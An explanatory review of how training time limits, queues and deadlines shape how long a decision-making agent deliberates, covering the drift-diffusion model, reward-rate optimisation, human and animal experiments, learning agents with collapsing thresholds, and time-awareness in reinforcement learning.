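# How training time limits shape when and how long an agent thinks

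## How long to think when time is shared among many decisions

An agent, meaning a person, animal or program that makes decisions, often has to choose how long to think before it acts. More thinking can improve a decision, but it also takes time. If the agent learns from experience, how long it comes to think depends partly on how its training limits or charges for that time.

Many decisions come in a queue. While a technician spends an hour diagnosing one machine, the others waiting for repair stay broken. No single job has a deadline, but thinking longer about one means giving up the reward the technician could have gained from other jobs in that time. Economists call this forgone reward the opportunity cost of time. The sensible goal in such a queue is a high reward rate, meaning the average reward per unit of time. A deliberation policy (the part of an agent's behaviour that decides when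 to think and for how long) is good if it makes that rate high.

Psychologists have worked this problem out most fully for very simple choices. In the standard task, a person watches a cloud of jittering dots, a few of which drift together to the left or right, and presses a key to report the direction. Watching longer makes the answer more reliable but leaves less time for the next cloud.

### The drift-diffusion model

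The usual mathematical account of such choices is the drift-diffusion model. It tracks the balance of evidence between the two answers, x, which starts at zero. In each short interval dt, x moves by a·dt toward the correct answer and receives a random jolt with variance c²·dt. The drift a measures how clear the evidence is, and c measures the noise. When x reaches the decision threshold, +z or −z, the decision-maker stops gathering evidence and gives the answer on that side. Errors occur when noise carries x to the wrong side first.

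The drift-diffusion model is a strong candidate for the right benchmark. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, compared six models of two-way choice and showed that all but one reduce to drift-diffusion under suitable settings. The model is the continuous form of a statistical test that Barnard and Wald developed in the 1940s, and no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average. It doesn't specify how high the threshold z should be.

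Three formulas settle that. Write D for the unavoidable pause, which covers everything in a trial except the deciding (seeing the stimulus, moving the finger, waiting for the next question). Then:

- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2az/c²))
- mean decision time = (z/a) · tanh(az/c²)
- reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + D)

Raising the threshold z reduces errors but makes decisions slower. When z is very small, accuracy rises in proportion to z while decision time rises only with z², so a little thought improves accuracy and adds almost no time. When z is large, decision time grows in proportion to z and there are hardly any errors left to remove. The best threshold is between these extremes, and Bogacz and colleagues proved that there is exactly one.

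With a = c = 1, the table gives the reward rate for an instant guess and for two thresholds, each at pauses of 1 and 5.

| Threshold z | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Reward rate, pause 1 | Reward rate, pause 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50.0% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.231 | 0.594 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.153 |

When the pause between questions is short, the hasty threshold of 0.5 earns the most. The careful decision-maker, who is right 88% of the time, earns exactly as much as someone pressing keys at random. When the pause is long, the order reverses. The two columns differ only in the length of the pause, not in the stimulus or the decision-maker's eyesight.

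Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, give the best threshold in closed form. For a = 1 it is

z* = D + c²/2 − (c²/2) · W(exp(1 + 2D/c²)),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). In the example this gives about 0.40 for a pause of 1 and 1.09 for a pause of 5. As the pause shrinks to nothing, so does z*. With no dead time at all, the best course is a pure reflex policy, acting at once without extra computation, because another question is always waiting and a coin-flip on each one pays faster than any amount of care.

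All this assumes that the threshold stays constant during a decision. A constant threshold is right when every question is equally hard, but theory favours one that falls over time when difficulty varies unpredictably or a deadline is approaching, as O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) note in their review, *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*.

### What a moment of thought has to earn

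The result does not depend on dots or diffusion. Suppose an agent that thinks for t ticks can expect a reward p(t) from its decision, and that the rest of the job takes D ticks whatever it does. Its reward rate is R(t) = p(t)/(t + D). Let g be the gain from one more tick, so that p(t+1) = p(t) + g. The new rate is

R(t+1) = (p(t) + g) / (t + D + 1).

This is a weighted average of the old rate R(t), with weight t + D, and the gain g, with weight 1, so another tick of thought raises the reward rate exactly when g is greater than R(t). If each tick brings less than the one before, the agent should keep thinking while the next tick's gain exceeds its average reward rate, and then act. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem and use it to work out when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food.

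If the technician's repairs work half the time without diagnosis, and each tick of diagnosis removes 40% of the remaining chance of failure, the success rates after zero to four ticks are 0.50, 0.70, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. A successful repair is assumed to be worth 1, and D includes the drive to each job.

| Ticks of thought | Chance of success | Gain from this tick | Rate if D = 4 | Rate if D = 10 |
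|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | **0.140** | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.0683 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.072 | 0.127 | **0.0686** |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.067 |

With D = 4, one tick of thought is best, because a second would add 0.120, less than the 0.140 per tick the technician already averages. With D = 10, the longer drive between jobs lowers that average so much that the second and third ticks each add more than that average, and three ticks are best. The repair is equally hard in both cases, but the technician gives up less by spending a tick on thought when the drive is longer.

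So an agent cannot determine how long to think from the current problem alone. It also needs to estimate the reward it earns on other problems, and that estimate comes from its experience with one particular queue of problems.

Nguyen and colleagues studied sequences of linked decisions, in which the right answer to one question tends to carry over to the next and the decision-maker learns the score only at the end. A good decision-maker starts each new question leaning towards its last answer. With a = c = 1, a threshold of 1 and a 10% chance that the answer switches, the formula for this starting point gives 0.71 for the second decision, which is 71% of the way to the threshold for repeating the first answer. Thinking about an early question therefore helps with later ones too. In a finite sequence, a decision-maker earns the highest reward rate by deliberating longer at first and answering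 faster towards the end.

### Do people find the best threshold?

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the theory on 80 people. Twenty judged moving dots in five seven-minute blocks. The other sixty judged whether asterisks filled more than half or less than half of a ten-by-ten grid, in ten four-minute blocks. A correct answer earned one cent, and the top earner in each group of twenty won $100. Because each block had a fixed length, slower participants got fewer questions.

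The researchers set the pause after each answer at 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. In a fourth condition, the pause was 0.5 seconds and each error added a 1.5-second penalty. Participants knew that pauses differed between blocks but not by how much. The fourth condition tests an odd consequence of the formulas. With a pause D and an error penalty P, the average time per reward is (decision time + D + P)/accuracy, minus P. Because the final P is a constant, only the sum D + P affects the best threshold. A person should therefore think equally long in the fourth condition and in the one with a 2-second pause after every answer.

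In both experiments, people correctly took longer to answer when pauses were longer, and they made fewer errors. Each person's thresholds also correlated with the calculated optimum (0.44 for the dots, 0.67 for easy grids, 0.25 for hard ones). But on average people set their thresholds too high, most clearly for the dots when the pause was short, and so thought longer than was optimal. The prediction about the sum of pause and penalty failed for the group as a whole.

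Among grid-task participants who earned more than the median, average thresholds were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones in seven of eight conditions, and the prediction about the sum held. The top 30% of earners across both experiments followed the theoretical relation between error rate and decision time almost throughout. This is limited evidence, because it is partly circular to pick out the people who earned most and then find that they used the thresholds that earn most. It is not wholly circular, because the calculation also assumes that these people decide by something like drift-diffusion, and a person who decided in another way would have had a different optimum. The result supports the claim that some people can use the best thresholds far better than it supports the claim that people generally do.

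Patrick Simen and colleagues had meanwhile tested nine people with many more trials each. Bogacz and colleagues (2010) report that the same pattern appeared there, with thresholds that rose as the pause lengthened and were above the optimum on average. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* adds that Simen's participants came close to optimal when pauses were long, though they still erred towards caution.

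One explanation for thinking too long is that people dislike being wrong, beyond the reward an error loses them. When Bogacz and colleagues fitted a model with an extra penalty for errors, the middle 60% of earners behaved as if each mistake lost them about half of what a correct answer earned, and the bottom tenth as if it lost them nearly all of it. Even without this dislike, people might think too long because the reward rate falls more steeply below the best threshold than above it. In the worked example with a pause of 5, a threshold half a unit too low loses about 6% of the maximum, while one half a unit too high loses about 3%. Someone unsure of the right level, perhaps because they judge the length of the pause badly, therefore does better to err upwards. Bogacz and colleagues also mention a preference for reward now over reward later, which would make people give more weight to the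 current question than to later ones.

Practice helps separate these explanations. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) had 17 adults do the dots task in 13 to 15 daily sessions. Each session had five five-minute blocks, and a different share of the dots moved together in each block: 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32%. The average pause was one second, and a correct answer earned two cents.

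Participants began slow and sped up with no significant change in accuracy, because they extracted evidence from the dots faster and lowered their thresholds. After five or six sessions, their thresholds on the three clearest stimuli matched the optimum, and they earned about 98% of the maximum reward rate on those stimuli. The apparent extra weight on accuracy was large at first but shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining deviation from the optimum was partly predictable from how imprecisely a person reproduced a one-second interval in a separate timing task. Both a preference for accuracy and imprecise timing therefore seem to contribute to the deviation, with the preference for accuracy dominating early and then fading.

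The 98% figure slightly overstates how close the participants came to the best policy, because the reward curve is fairly flat near its top. They seem to have used one threshold for all three clear stimuli, which barely reduced their reward. The two hardest stimuli are more informative. When no dots moved together, there was nothing to find out, and the best policy was to guess at once. People kept looking, even after weeks of practice, and earned 78% of what they could have. Nobody had told them that some blocks contained no signal, so part of this may be reasonable doubt. Still, these well-practised participants, who were good at setting how long to think when thinking helped, were poor at noticing when it didn't.

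Other studies broadly support this. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalysed data from people who combined information from several senses and found near-optimal reward rates. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports near-optimal reward rates in trained rats, at least over the range of difficulty they encountered, but not in rats still learning. One example rat responded slowly at first, then faster as its accuracy rose. Balci and colleagues suggest that a learner might start slowly because looking longer at an unfamiliar stimulus improves later decisions as well as the present one. If so, a reward rate measured during training understates the value of early thinking.

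*Of monkeys and men* points out that most of these human studies fit models with a constant threshold. They therefore cannot show how close people come to the best policy when the threshold can take any shape, although a moving threshold may earn only slightly more reward.

Unlike these experiments, *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2018) mixed decisions of known but different value within one block, where opportunity cost matters most. Participants watched a canoe step left or right every half second and had to say which end of the screen it would eventually reach. The canoe's position was the accumulated evidence, so its position when a person answered showed their threshold. In forty one-minute blocks, easy questions with large stakes were randomly mixed with hard questions with small stakes, and a cue showed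 which kind was coming. The best strategy was to answer the hard questions on very little evidence and leave more of the minute for the easy ones, but several participants never learned it. When the researchers removed the cue, people tried to work out how hard each question was before choosing a threshold, although using a single falling threshold for all questions would have earned more.

### Agents that learn when to stop

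Using the formulas to find the best threshold requires knowing the drift, the noise and the pause, none of which a learner knows at the start. Khodadadi and colleagues compared ten accounts of how people adjust their thresholds after feedback. Reinforcement learning models, which change behaviour according to the reward it brings, fitted most participants best. These models are based on the semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying lengths of time. A standard way to learn in this setting is to keep a running estimate of the average reward rate, multiply it by the time each action took, and subtract the result from that action's reward. The learner thus estimates from experience how much reward it gives up by spending time on an action. *Learning to maximize reward rate* presents a model based on this principle, which starts with thresholds that are too high and lowers them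 with experience, much as Balci's participants did.

A simpler design has no threshold. In *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024) gave an artificial agent three actions: Left, Right and Wait. The agent gained 20 points for a correct answer and lost 50 for a wrong one. Each time it waited, it lost 1 point and received another noisy sample. Its state was the running total of the evidence, and it learned through Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state.

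At first the agent answered on almost no evidence. Over 2,400 trials, Wait came to have the highest expected value across a widening range of totals around zero, until the agent answered only when the total reached about 20 in either direction. Nobody had programmed this threshold, yet the agent's accuracy and response times closely followed the drift-diffusion formulas given above, with 20 in place of z. The agent learned to wait longer, whereas people start out waiting too long and learn to answer sooner.

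The design can also fail. When the researchers allowed too narrow a range of evidence totals, waiting looked best everywhere and the agent never answered. This is partly because the agent discounted future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so it lost 10 points in total by waiting for ever but 15 on average by guessing blindly. An agent that can never become confident enough to answer therefore does better by waiting.

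A deeper difference from the human experiments is that Esmaily's agent received a fixed penalty per sample and learned nothing during the gaps between trials. Its training would not have led it to think longer if those gaps had grown from one second to ten. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* similarly trained a neural network agent with a penalty of 0, 0.005 or 0.01 per extra observation. Larger penalties led to fewer observations, especially for noisy stimuli, which were also the only ones on which accuracy fell. Both agents learned sensible stopping rules for the penalty their designers chose, but neither had to work out what its time was worth. A fixed penalty produces the same behaviour as the true opportunity cost only if the designer sets it equal to the best attainable reward rate, which changes whenever the queue does.

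### Planning is not perception

This may not all carry over to an agent that thinks by planning, such as a program searching through possible moves. In the dots task, independent samples of evidence arrive from outside at a steady rate, and enough of them will drive the error rate as close to zero as one likes. Planning only reworks what the agent already has in its model of the world, its memory and the problem as stated. If the model is wrong, more planning can make the agent surer of a bad answer. Successive steps of thought also depend on each other, and many may change nothing before one overturns the plan.

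The rule about the next tick still holds here, because its derivation doesn't depend on where the gain comes from. It needs some care when gains arrive unevenly, since a tick that is worthless alone may be worth taking as the first of five. The specific formulas for error rate and decision time no longer hold, and a single best threshold is no longer guaranteed. A planning agent also has a harder estimation problem, because it must judge the value of computation (the expected improvement in its decision from more thinking, minus the value of the time used) without a steady drift to extrapolate from.

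The border between sampling and calculating is not perfectly sharp. One participant in the grid experiment of Bogacz and colleagues reported that when a grid was hard to judge, "I will roughly count each row", and took up to 9.1 seconds to answer. All the information was already on the screen, so this person had stopped sampling and started calculating. The researchers accepted that drift-diffusion would describe such behaviour less well.

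## How a deadline changes when to stop thinking

A deadline is the latest moment at which one particular decision still counts. When jobs wait in a queue, each tick of thinking slightly reduces the reward from other jobs. With a deadline and no queue, thinking loses no reward until the deadline passes, and then the agent loses all of it. The agent therefore has to weigh how much another tick would improve the decision against the chance that the tick makes it late.

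Now suppose the technician has only one repair to do, with no queue, and the customer will leave after exactly 10 ticks. Diagnosis raises the chance of success as before, and the rest of the job still takes D = 4 ticks. The technician should spend all six available ticks on diagnosis, because each one improves the odds and leftover time is worth nothing. The repair then works 97.7% of the time. A seventh tick of diagnosis would reduce that to zero, because the job would run past the deadline. When there was a queue, with the same D, one tick of diagnosis was best.

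Now suppose the customer is equally likely to leave after 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 ticks, and the technician doesn't know which.

| Ticks of thought | Chance the repair works | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 1.0 | **0.820** |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.8 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.6 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.4 | 0.384 |
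| 6 | 0.977 | 0.2 | 0.195 |

The technician does best to stop thinking after two ticks. A deadline known to be 8 would allow four, but 8 is only the average here, and a technician who planned for it would succeed only 56% of the time. The third tick makes the repair 7 percentage points more likely to work, but it brings a one-in-five chance that the customer has already gone.

An agent can also face a fixed deadline with an unreliable clock. Suppose the customer leaves at noon, which is 8 ticks away by the technician's watch, but the watch may be up to two ticks fast or slow. If all five possible errors are equally likely, the time left is again anywhere from 6 to 10 ticks, and two ticks of thought are again best. The decision is the same as with a random deadline, but a better watch would help only when the deadline is fixed. If an accurate watch confirmed the 8 ticks, the technician could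 usefully think for two more ticks.

### Why the threshold should fall

The technician chose a thinking time in advance. An agent that gathers evidence can do better by deciding when to stop based on what it has seen so far, as in the drift-diffusion model. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best rule for when to stop if a deadline may interrupt the agent first.

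In their model each time step brings one noisy sample, and the agent keeps a running probability p that the first of two answers is correct. A wrong answer costs 1, each step costs c, and missing the deadline costs d. The agent minimises

P(wrong answer, in time) + c · (average time taken) + d · P(late).

If the agent stops now, it picks the likelier answer, and its expected loss is min(p, 1 − p). The proof compares this with the expected loss from continuing. When p is 0 or 1, more evidence cannot help, so continuing has the higher expected loss. Between those extremes, the expected loss from continuing is a concave curve, while the expected loss from stopping is a tent that peaks at p = 0.5. The two curves can cross at most twice, so the agent should continue while p lies inside a single interval around 0.5 and stop once p leaves it. The edges of that interval are the decision thresholds.

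If an agent holds the same belief p at two successive moments, the expected error from stopping is the same at both, but the expected loss from continuing is at least as high at the later moment because the deadline is closer. Any belief that justifies another sample at the later moment therefore also justified one at the earlier moment, so the interval of beliefs that justify sampling can shrink but never widen. The result is a collapsing threshold, which is a decision threshold that falls as time passes within one decision.

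In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the confidence at which an agent should stop sampling falls over the last few steps before a known deadline. Each sample points to the correct answer 55% of the time and, with their usual settings, carries a penalty of 0.001. If there is time for only one more sample, it can change the agent's answer only if the agent is less than 55% sure. With the penalty, the sample is worth taking only below 54.9%. Working backwards gives thresholds of 59.6% with two samples left and 63.9% with three.

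A deadline gives the agent a reason to answer early only when taking time has a cost, such as the small cost c here, or when the agent is unsure when the deadline will come. Without that cost, and with an exact clock, the agent would lose nothing by taking every sample and answering at the last possible moment, just as the technician with a known deadline used all six ticks.

In the simulations, the threshold collapsed sooner when the average deadline fell from 40 steps to 30 or 25. It also did so when the deadline became less predictable, because the risk of being cut off began earlier. A larger penalty for lateness, d, had the same effect, but weakly, since the effect grew only with the logarithm of d. Frazier and Yu therefore predicted that people with a poor sense of time should answer sooner and less accurately under a deadline.

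The result depends on two conditions. The first is that d is at least 0.5, so missing the deadline is never better than guessing. If the penalty for lateness is smaller, an undecided agent may prefer to let time run out, and its threshold can rise. This could happen when a fallback action replaces a late answer, as in the language-model experiments in *Late but Valuable* (2026).

The second condition is that the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive soon as time passes. A customer who leaves either very early or very late violates it, since the technician can relax once the early risk has passed. A deadline with a constant risk of arriving satisfies it, but the best threshold then stays flat, because the agent learns nothing about how much time is left from having lasted this long. Frazier and Yu also state that the interval must eventually close whenever the deadline is certain to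 come. This seems to be a slip, because their proof needs the chance of the deadline arriving in the next step to approach 1, which doesn't happen when the risk is constant.

### Hard questions also lower the threshold

A threshold may fall over time even without a deadline. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, studied an agent that chooses between two options, has no deadline and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time. The best threshold is constant if the agent knows the difference in value between the options but not which is better. If it doesn't know the difference either, the best threshold falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed.

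After a long stretch of balanced evidence, an agent that knows there is a sizeable gap between the options should treat the balance as bad luck and in effect start afresh. An agent that doesn't know the gap should conclude that the options are probably almost equal, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm and further study isn't worth the time. Under the settings of one simulation, the best threshold is approximately 10/(1 + t), which falls to half its initial value after one unit of time and to a tenth after nine.

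A set of questions with mixed difficulty therefore produces a falling threshold even without a deadline. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that practically any threshold shape is optimal under some schedule of penalties for time spent, so the shape alone cannot show that a deadline caused it. An experimenter has to change the deadline, keep the questions the same, and see whether the threshold moves.

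Even establishing that a threshold falls is hard, because researchers have to infer it from answers and response times. The usual clue is that slow answers are less accurate. In the plain drift-diffusion model, where the threshold is constant and the evidence is equally clear on every trial, fast and slow answers are equally accurate. A falling threshold makes slow answers less accurate because they rest on less evidence. But variable drift also makes them less accurate, even when the threshold is constant. If attention wanders and the evidence is clearer on some trials than others, the clear trials finish early with mostly correct answers, and the late answers come disproportionately from the less clear trials.

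O'Connell and colleagues describe a study by Hawkins and others that compared how well constant-threshold and falling-threshold models fitted several sets of human and monkey data. Models with constant thresholds and variable drift scored better on most of the datasets, but the comparison somewhat favoured them. The falling-threshold models also included variable drift, plus extra parameters for the shape of the fall, and the scoring method penalises extra parameters. A simpler version lacked features that often matter for fitting response times. The comparison also left out the simplest falling threshold, a straight line, which *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation* writes as a − t · tan θ, where a is the starting height and θ is the angle of descent. A later study found that adding a straight-line threshold improved the fit.

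In brain recordings from monkeys judging moving dots, Hanks and colleagues found neurons whose activity rose for both answers as time passed, regardless of how the dots moved. The activity rose more steeply when the monkeys were under pressure to be fast. Neuroscientists call this an urgency signal. Adding the same growing amount to the evidence for both answers brings each closer to a fixed threshold, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold over time. Hanks and colleagues set the size of the signal in their model from the recordings rather than fitting it to behaviour, and the model still matched the monkeys' choices and response times well. This result makes it hard to argue that thresholds never fall, but it doesn't show how often people use a falling threshold or how well they tune it.

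### People under deadlines

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) tested Frazier and Yu's predictions on ten people. Participants judged clouds of dots in which 16% moved together, first with no time limit and then with a deadline of either 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. A correct answer in time earned about one cent, while a wrong or late answer earned nothing. Guessing was therefore always better than not answering, and just before the deadline participants should have been willing to answer on almost no evidence. The researchers also measured how precise each person's timing was by having them reproduce intervals of one to about four seconds.

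The deadlines made participants faster but less accurate. Among answers given within 800 milliseconds, the average response time dropped from 602 milliseconds in the free sessions to about 520 under either deadline, and accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%. Participants missed 1.7% of the short deadlines and 0.4% of the long ones. If they had answered at the pace of their unlimited blocks from the same days, they would have missed 9.1% of the short deadlines and 3.3% of the long ones.

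But they didn't become nearly indifferent to the evidence as time ran out. In the last 50 milliseconds before the deadline, accuracy was still 78% among the nine people in the short condition who answered that late often enough to measure, and 76% among the four in the long condition. Accuracy didn't fall all the way to 50% under the best thresholds in the researchers' simulations either, so chance is too strict a standard, but people's accuracy declined much less steeply than the optimum required. The prediction that people with less precise timing would lower their thresholds earlier also failed. None of the measures showed this, and two correlations ran the opposite way, though one of those disappeared when the researchers left out a participant whose data fitted poorly.

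Karşılar and colleagues then simulated constant thresholds with variable drift, and accuracy declined with response time in those simulations too. The simplest account of their data is that people chose a lower threshold for the whole block and kept it constant within each decision. The researchers suggest that decisions of under a second may be too short for people to adjust partway through, or that people mind errors more than missed trials.

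The experiment also gave participants little reason to learn a last-moment guess. Guessing on every trial they missed would have produced an extra correct answer on less than 1% of trials. A falling threshold would also have allowed more care early on, but with so few near misses, a somewhat lower constant threshold would have brought most of the gain. The result is therefore better read as a failure to find fine tuning under a mild deadline than as evidence that people can't do it. Other experiments did find signs of it. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites work by Thura and colleagues in which people settled for lower confidence as a deadline approached, and work by Murphy and colleagues in which falling thresholds described choices under a deadline well.

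*Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) tested unannounced deadlines. Four people judged dots, of which 0 to 51.2% moved together, so the difficulty varied widely. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and were told to earn as many points per minute as possible. Once their routine was stable, they did ten sessions under these rules. In the next twenty sessions, a random half of the trials had a hidden deadline, different each time. If a participant hadn't answered by then, the trial stopped, much as it did whenever someone blinked, and the score stayed the same. The researchers set the deadlines to cancel about 10% of trials if behaviour didn't change. The final ten sessions had no deadlines.

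This design falls outside Frazier and Yu's theorem. On their scale, the penalty for a cancelled trial is exactly 0.5, the lowest value they allow. Because half the trials had no deadline, someone who had been watching for a long time was probably on one of those trials, so the risk of meeting a deadline was lower than before. Kira and colleagues therefore calculated each person's best threshold numerically. It fell with time even in the first phase, as expected when trials vary in difficulty, and it was lower in the second phase.

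All four people sped up. Response times dropped by 34% on average on trials with no coherent motion, where long thought was least useful, and by 9% on trials with the clearest motion. Accuracy dropped slightly. The deadlines cancelled between 1.4% and 4.3% of trials. Three of the four people became 15 to 40% faster in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancellations. People tended to answer faster straight after a cancellation and then gradually slow down again.

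The researchers estimated the thresholds without assuming a particular shape. The estimated thresholds fell over the course of each decision, were lower once deadlines began, and yielded about 99% of the best possible rate in both phases. In the simulations, three of the four would have earned less in the second phase if they had kept their old thresholds.

Policies can differ considerably and still reach the 99% figure. The calculated optimal curve had much the same shape for everyone, but the estimated threshold curves had a distinct shape for each person, which that person mostly stretched or shrank when the deadlines began. So people moved in the right direction and reached a good result without adopting the optimal curve. The estimated curves are also uncertain because the model assumes that drift depends only on the share of dots moving together, so if attention wandered from trial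 to trial, that could show up as a fall in the threshold. The conclusion that people lowered their thresholds under the deadlines is safer than any claim about exactly how the thresholds fell.

When the deadlines ended, three people slowed down again, but their thresholds stayed below those of the first phase, even though the rules were the same as in that phase. Kira and colleagues speculate that participants still believed taking longer might be a disadvantage, or allowed for the chance that conditions would change again.

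### A learning agent with a two-second limit

Manneschi, Gigante and colleagues (2022), in *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries*, built a reinforcement learning agent that had to learn from scratch that time was limited, unlike anyone in these experiments. It received a noisy signal, one sample every 10 milliseconds, and had to report whether the signal's average was positive or negative. At each step it could choose Right, Left or Wait. It earned a reward for a correct answer within two seconds, and nothing for a wrong answer or for waiting past the limit. The average changed from one episode (a single run of the task) to the next, so some episodes were easy and others nearly hopeless. Each episode held one decision, so the deadline was also the end of the episode.

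The agent had ten running averages of the signal, over timescales from 0.1 to 10 seconds. It also had ten clock units that started each episode at 0 and rose towards 1 at different speeds, following 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ spanning the same range. All twenty inputs were slightly noisy. The agent scored each action by a weighted sum of these inputs and chose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. It learned the weights by trial and error.

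At the start of training, the agent acted at random after a random wait. It first learned to respond faster, by the same amount for easy and hard signals, and late answers almost vanished. It began to tell strong signals from weak ones only after that, and response times rose again because waiting now brought information it could use. Esmaily's agent, which was penalized for every sample, had also learned to wait longer, but without first speeding up to meet a time limit.

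The trained agent had no explicit threshold. Most of the time it was almost certain to wait, and it tended to answer in short windows when its fast and slow averages of the signal agreed for roughly a tenth of a second. To find an effective threshold, Manneschi and colleagues isolated the part of the preference for waiting that depended only on the clock. This part rose for about 200 milliseconds and then fell until the two-second limit. The strength of the signal evidence when the agent answered correctly followed the same curve. The fast clock units produced the rise because they reach their ceiling early and the agent had learned to wait more when their activity was high. The slow units kept climbing throughout the episode, and the agent had learned to become more likely to answer as they did.

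The initial rise is consistent with Frazier and Yu, because their threshold applies to the agent's belief and their model makes every trial equally hard. When difficulty varies, reaching a given level of confidence takes more evidence after a long wait than after a short one. Manneschi and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had found a similar rise and fall to be optimal for decisions with limited time.

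A version of the agent that had all its signal averages but no clock units answered at a roughly constant level of evidence and showed no collapse. The signal averages also build up during an episode, but they are a poor clock because they build up quickly when the signal is strong and slowly when it is weak. A third version, with a single signal average and a single clock unit, learned a threshold that only fell, without the initial rise. The agent without a clock was still fairly accurate, about as good as the best simple constant-threshold model tested, though worse than the full agent. This suggests that an agent that cannot track time can still learn a sensible average speed from a deadline, but cannot learn to speed up at the right moment.

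The collapse may not be due to the deadline alone. Waiting carried no penalty, and an observer that adds up the whole signal becomes more accurate the longer it waits. With a perfect clock and memory, and reward only for being right, an agent would do best to use the full two seconds every time, but this one usually answered well before that. One likely reason is its noisy clock, since uncertainty about the deadline favours an earlier collapse. Another is a preference for immediate reward, which the researchers mention when explaining the early phase of training. With that preference, mixed difficulty would also have contributed, because long waits on weak signals would not have been worth the delay.

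An agent can also have the right information and still stop badly. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small language models that could query an information source judged correctly whether the results were useful, but they rarely stopped querying because of that judgement, and their stopping point depended on the deadline. When the surrounding software used the models' judgements to decide when to stop, it did about as well as the unaided models or better in 18 of 20 tests on sources that worked or recovered from failure. Manneschi's agent learned to use both evidence and time to decide when to stop. It had an easier task, but its training also rewarded the stopping decision directly.

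Manneschi and colleagues varied the time limit. Accuracy rose as the limit grew, and the effective threshold changed shape. With a very short limit, the threshold only fell. With limits of 2 and 10 seconds, it rose, peaked and returned to its starting level after about 1 and 5 seconds respectively, so the learned policy stretched roughly in proportion to the time available.

However, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch for every limit and never gave 10 seconds to an agent trained with 2. The clock units measured time since the start of the episode, and the agent's input didn't include the limit. That didn't matter during training, because the time remaining was always 2 seconds minus the time elapsed. Given 10 seconds, the same agent would receive the same clock readings as before and would presumably still hurry to answer within the first 2.

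## Episode limits and whether the agent can see the clock

Manneschi's agent made one decision per episode. Most reinforcement learning episodes contain many decisions, and the trainer ends the episode after a fixed number of steps, called the episode horizon. The horizon limits the whole episode but sets no deadline for any single decision.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that trainers impose time limits for two reasons. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has 300 steps to get as far as it can and nothing afterwards counts. In other cases the limit is there only to help training. The task could go on forever, but the trainer resets it every few hundred steps so that the agent meets more varied situations. The agent needs a different learning rule in each case.

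### What to learn when time runs out

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value v(s) for each state s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm shifts v(s) towards a target y. The usual target is r + γ·v(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of later rewards. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

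If the limit is part of the task, nothing comes after it, and the target is

- y = r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit
- y = r + γ·v(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise.

Here T is the limit and t is the number of steps taken, so the value depends on the time left as well as the state. The agent therefore needs an input that includes the remaining time or lets the agent infer it. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. If the limit never changes, elapsed time works equally well, as it did for Manneschi's agent.

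If the limit is only a convenience, the target is

- y = r, if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell over
- y = r + γ·v(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out.

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. When the episode is cut off, the agent counts the reward it expects it would have received if the episode had continued. It doesn't need to see a clock, because the remaining time doesn't affect what it should do.

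### How a hidden limit looks from inside

An agent that faces a real time limit but cannot see the clock cannot tell the first step from the last if the state looks the same. The episode sometimes continues from that state and sometimes stops, so to the agent the limit looks like a random chance of termination.

Suppose an agent that can't see the clock stays in one state, earns 1 per step without discounting, and is always cut off after 10 steps. Its estimate of future reward, v, is trained toward 1 + v on the first nine steps and toward 1 on the tenth. The estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10, which is correct on the first step but ten times too high on the last. Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained agents to balance a pole. The time-aware agent's estimate declined as the limit approached, while the agent without access to the time learned a constant estimate.

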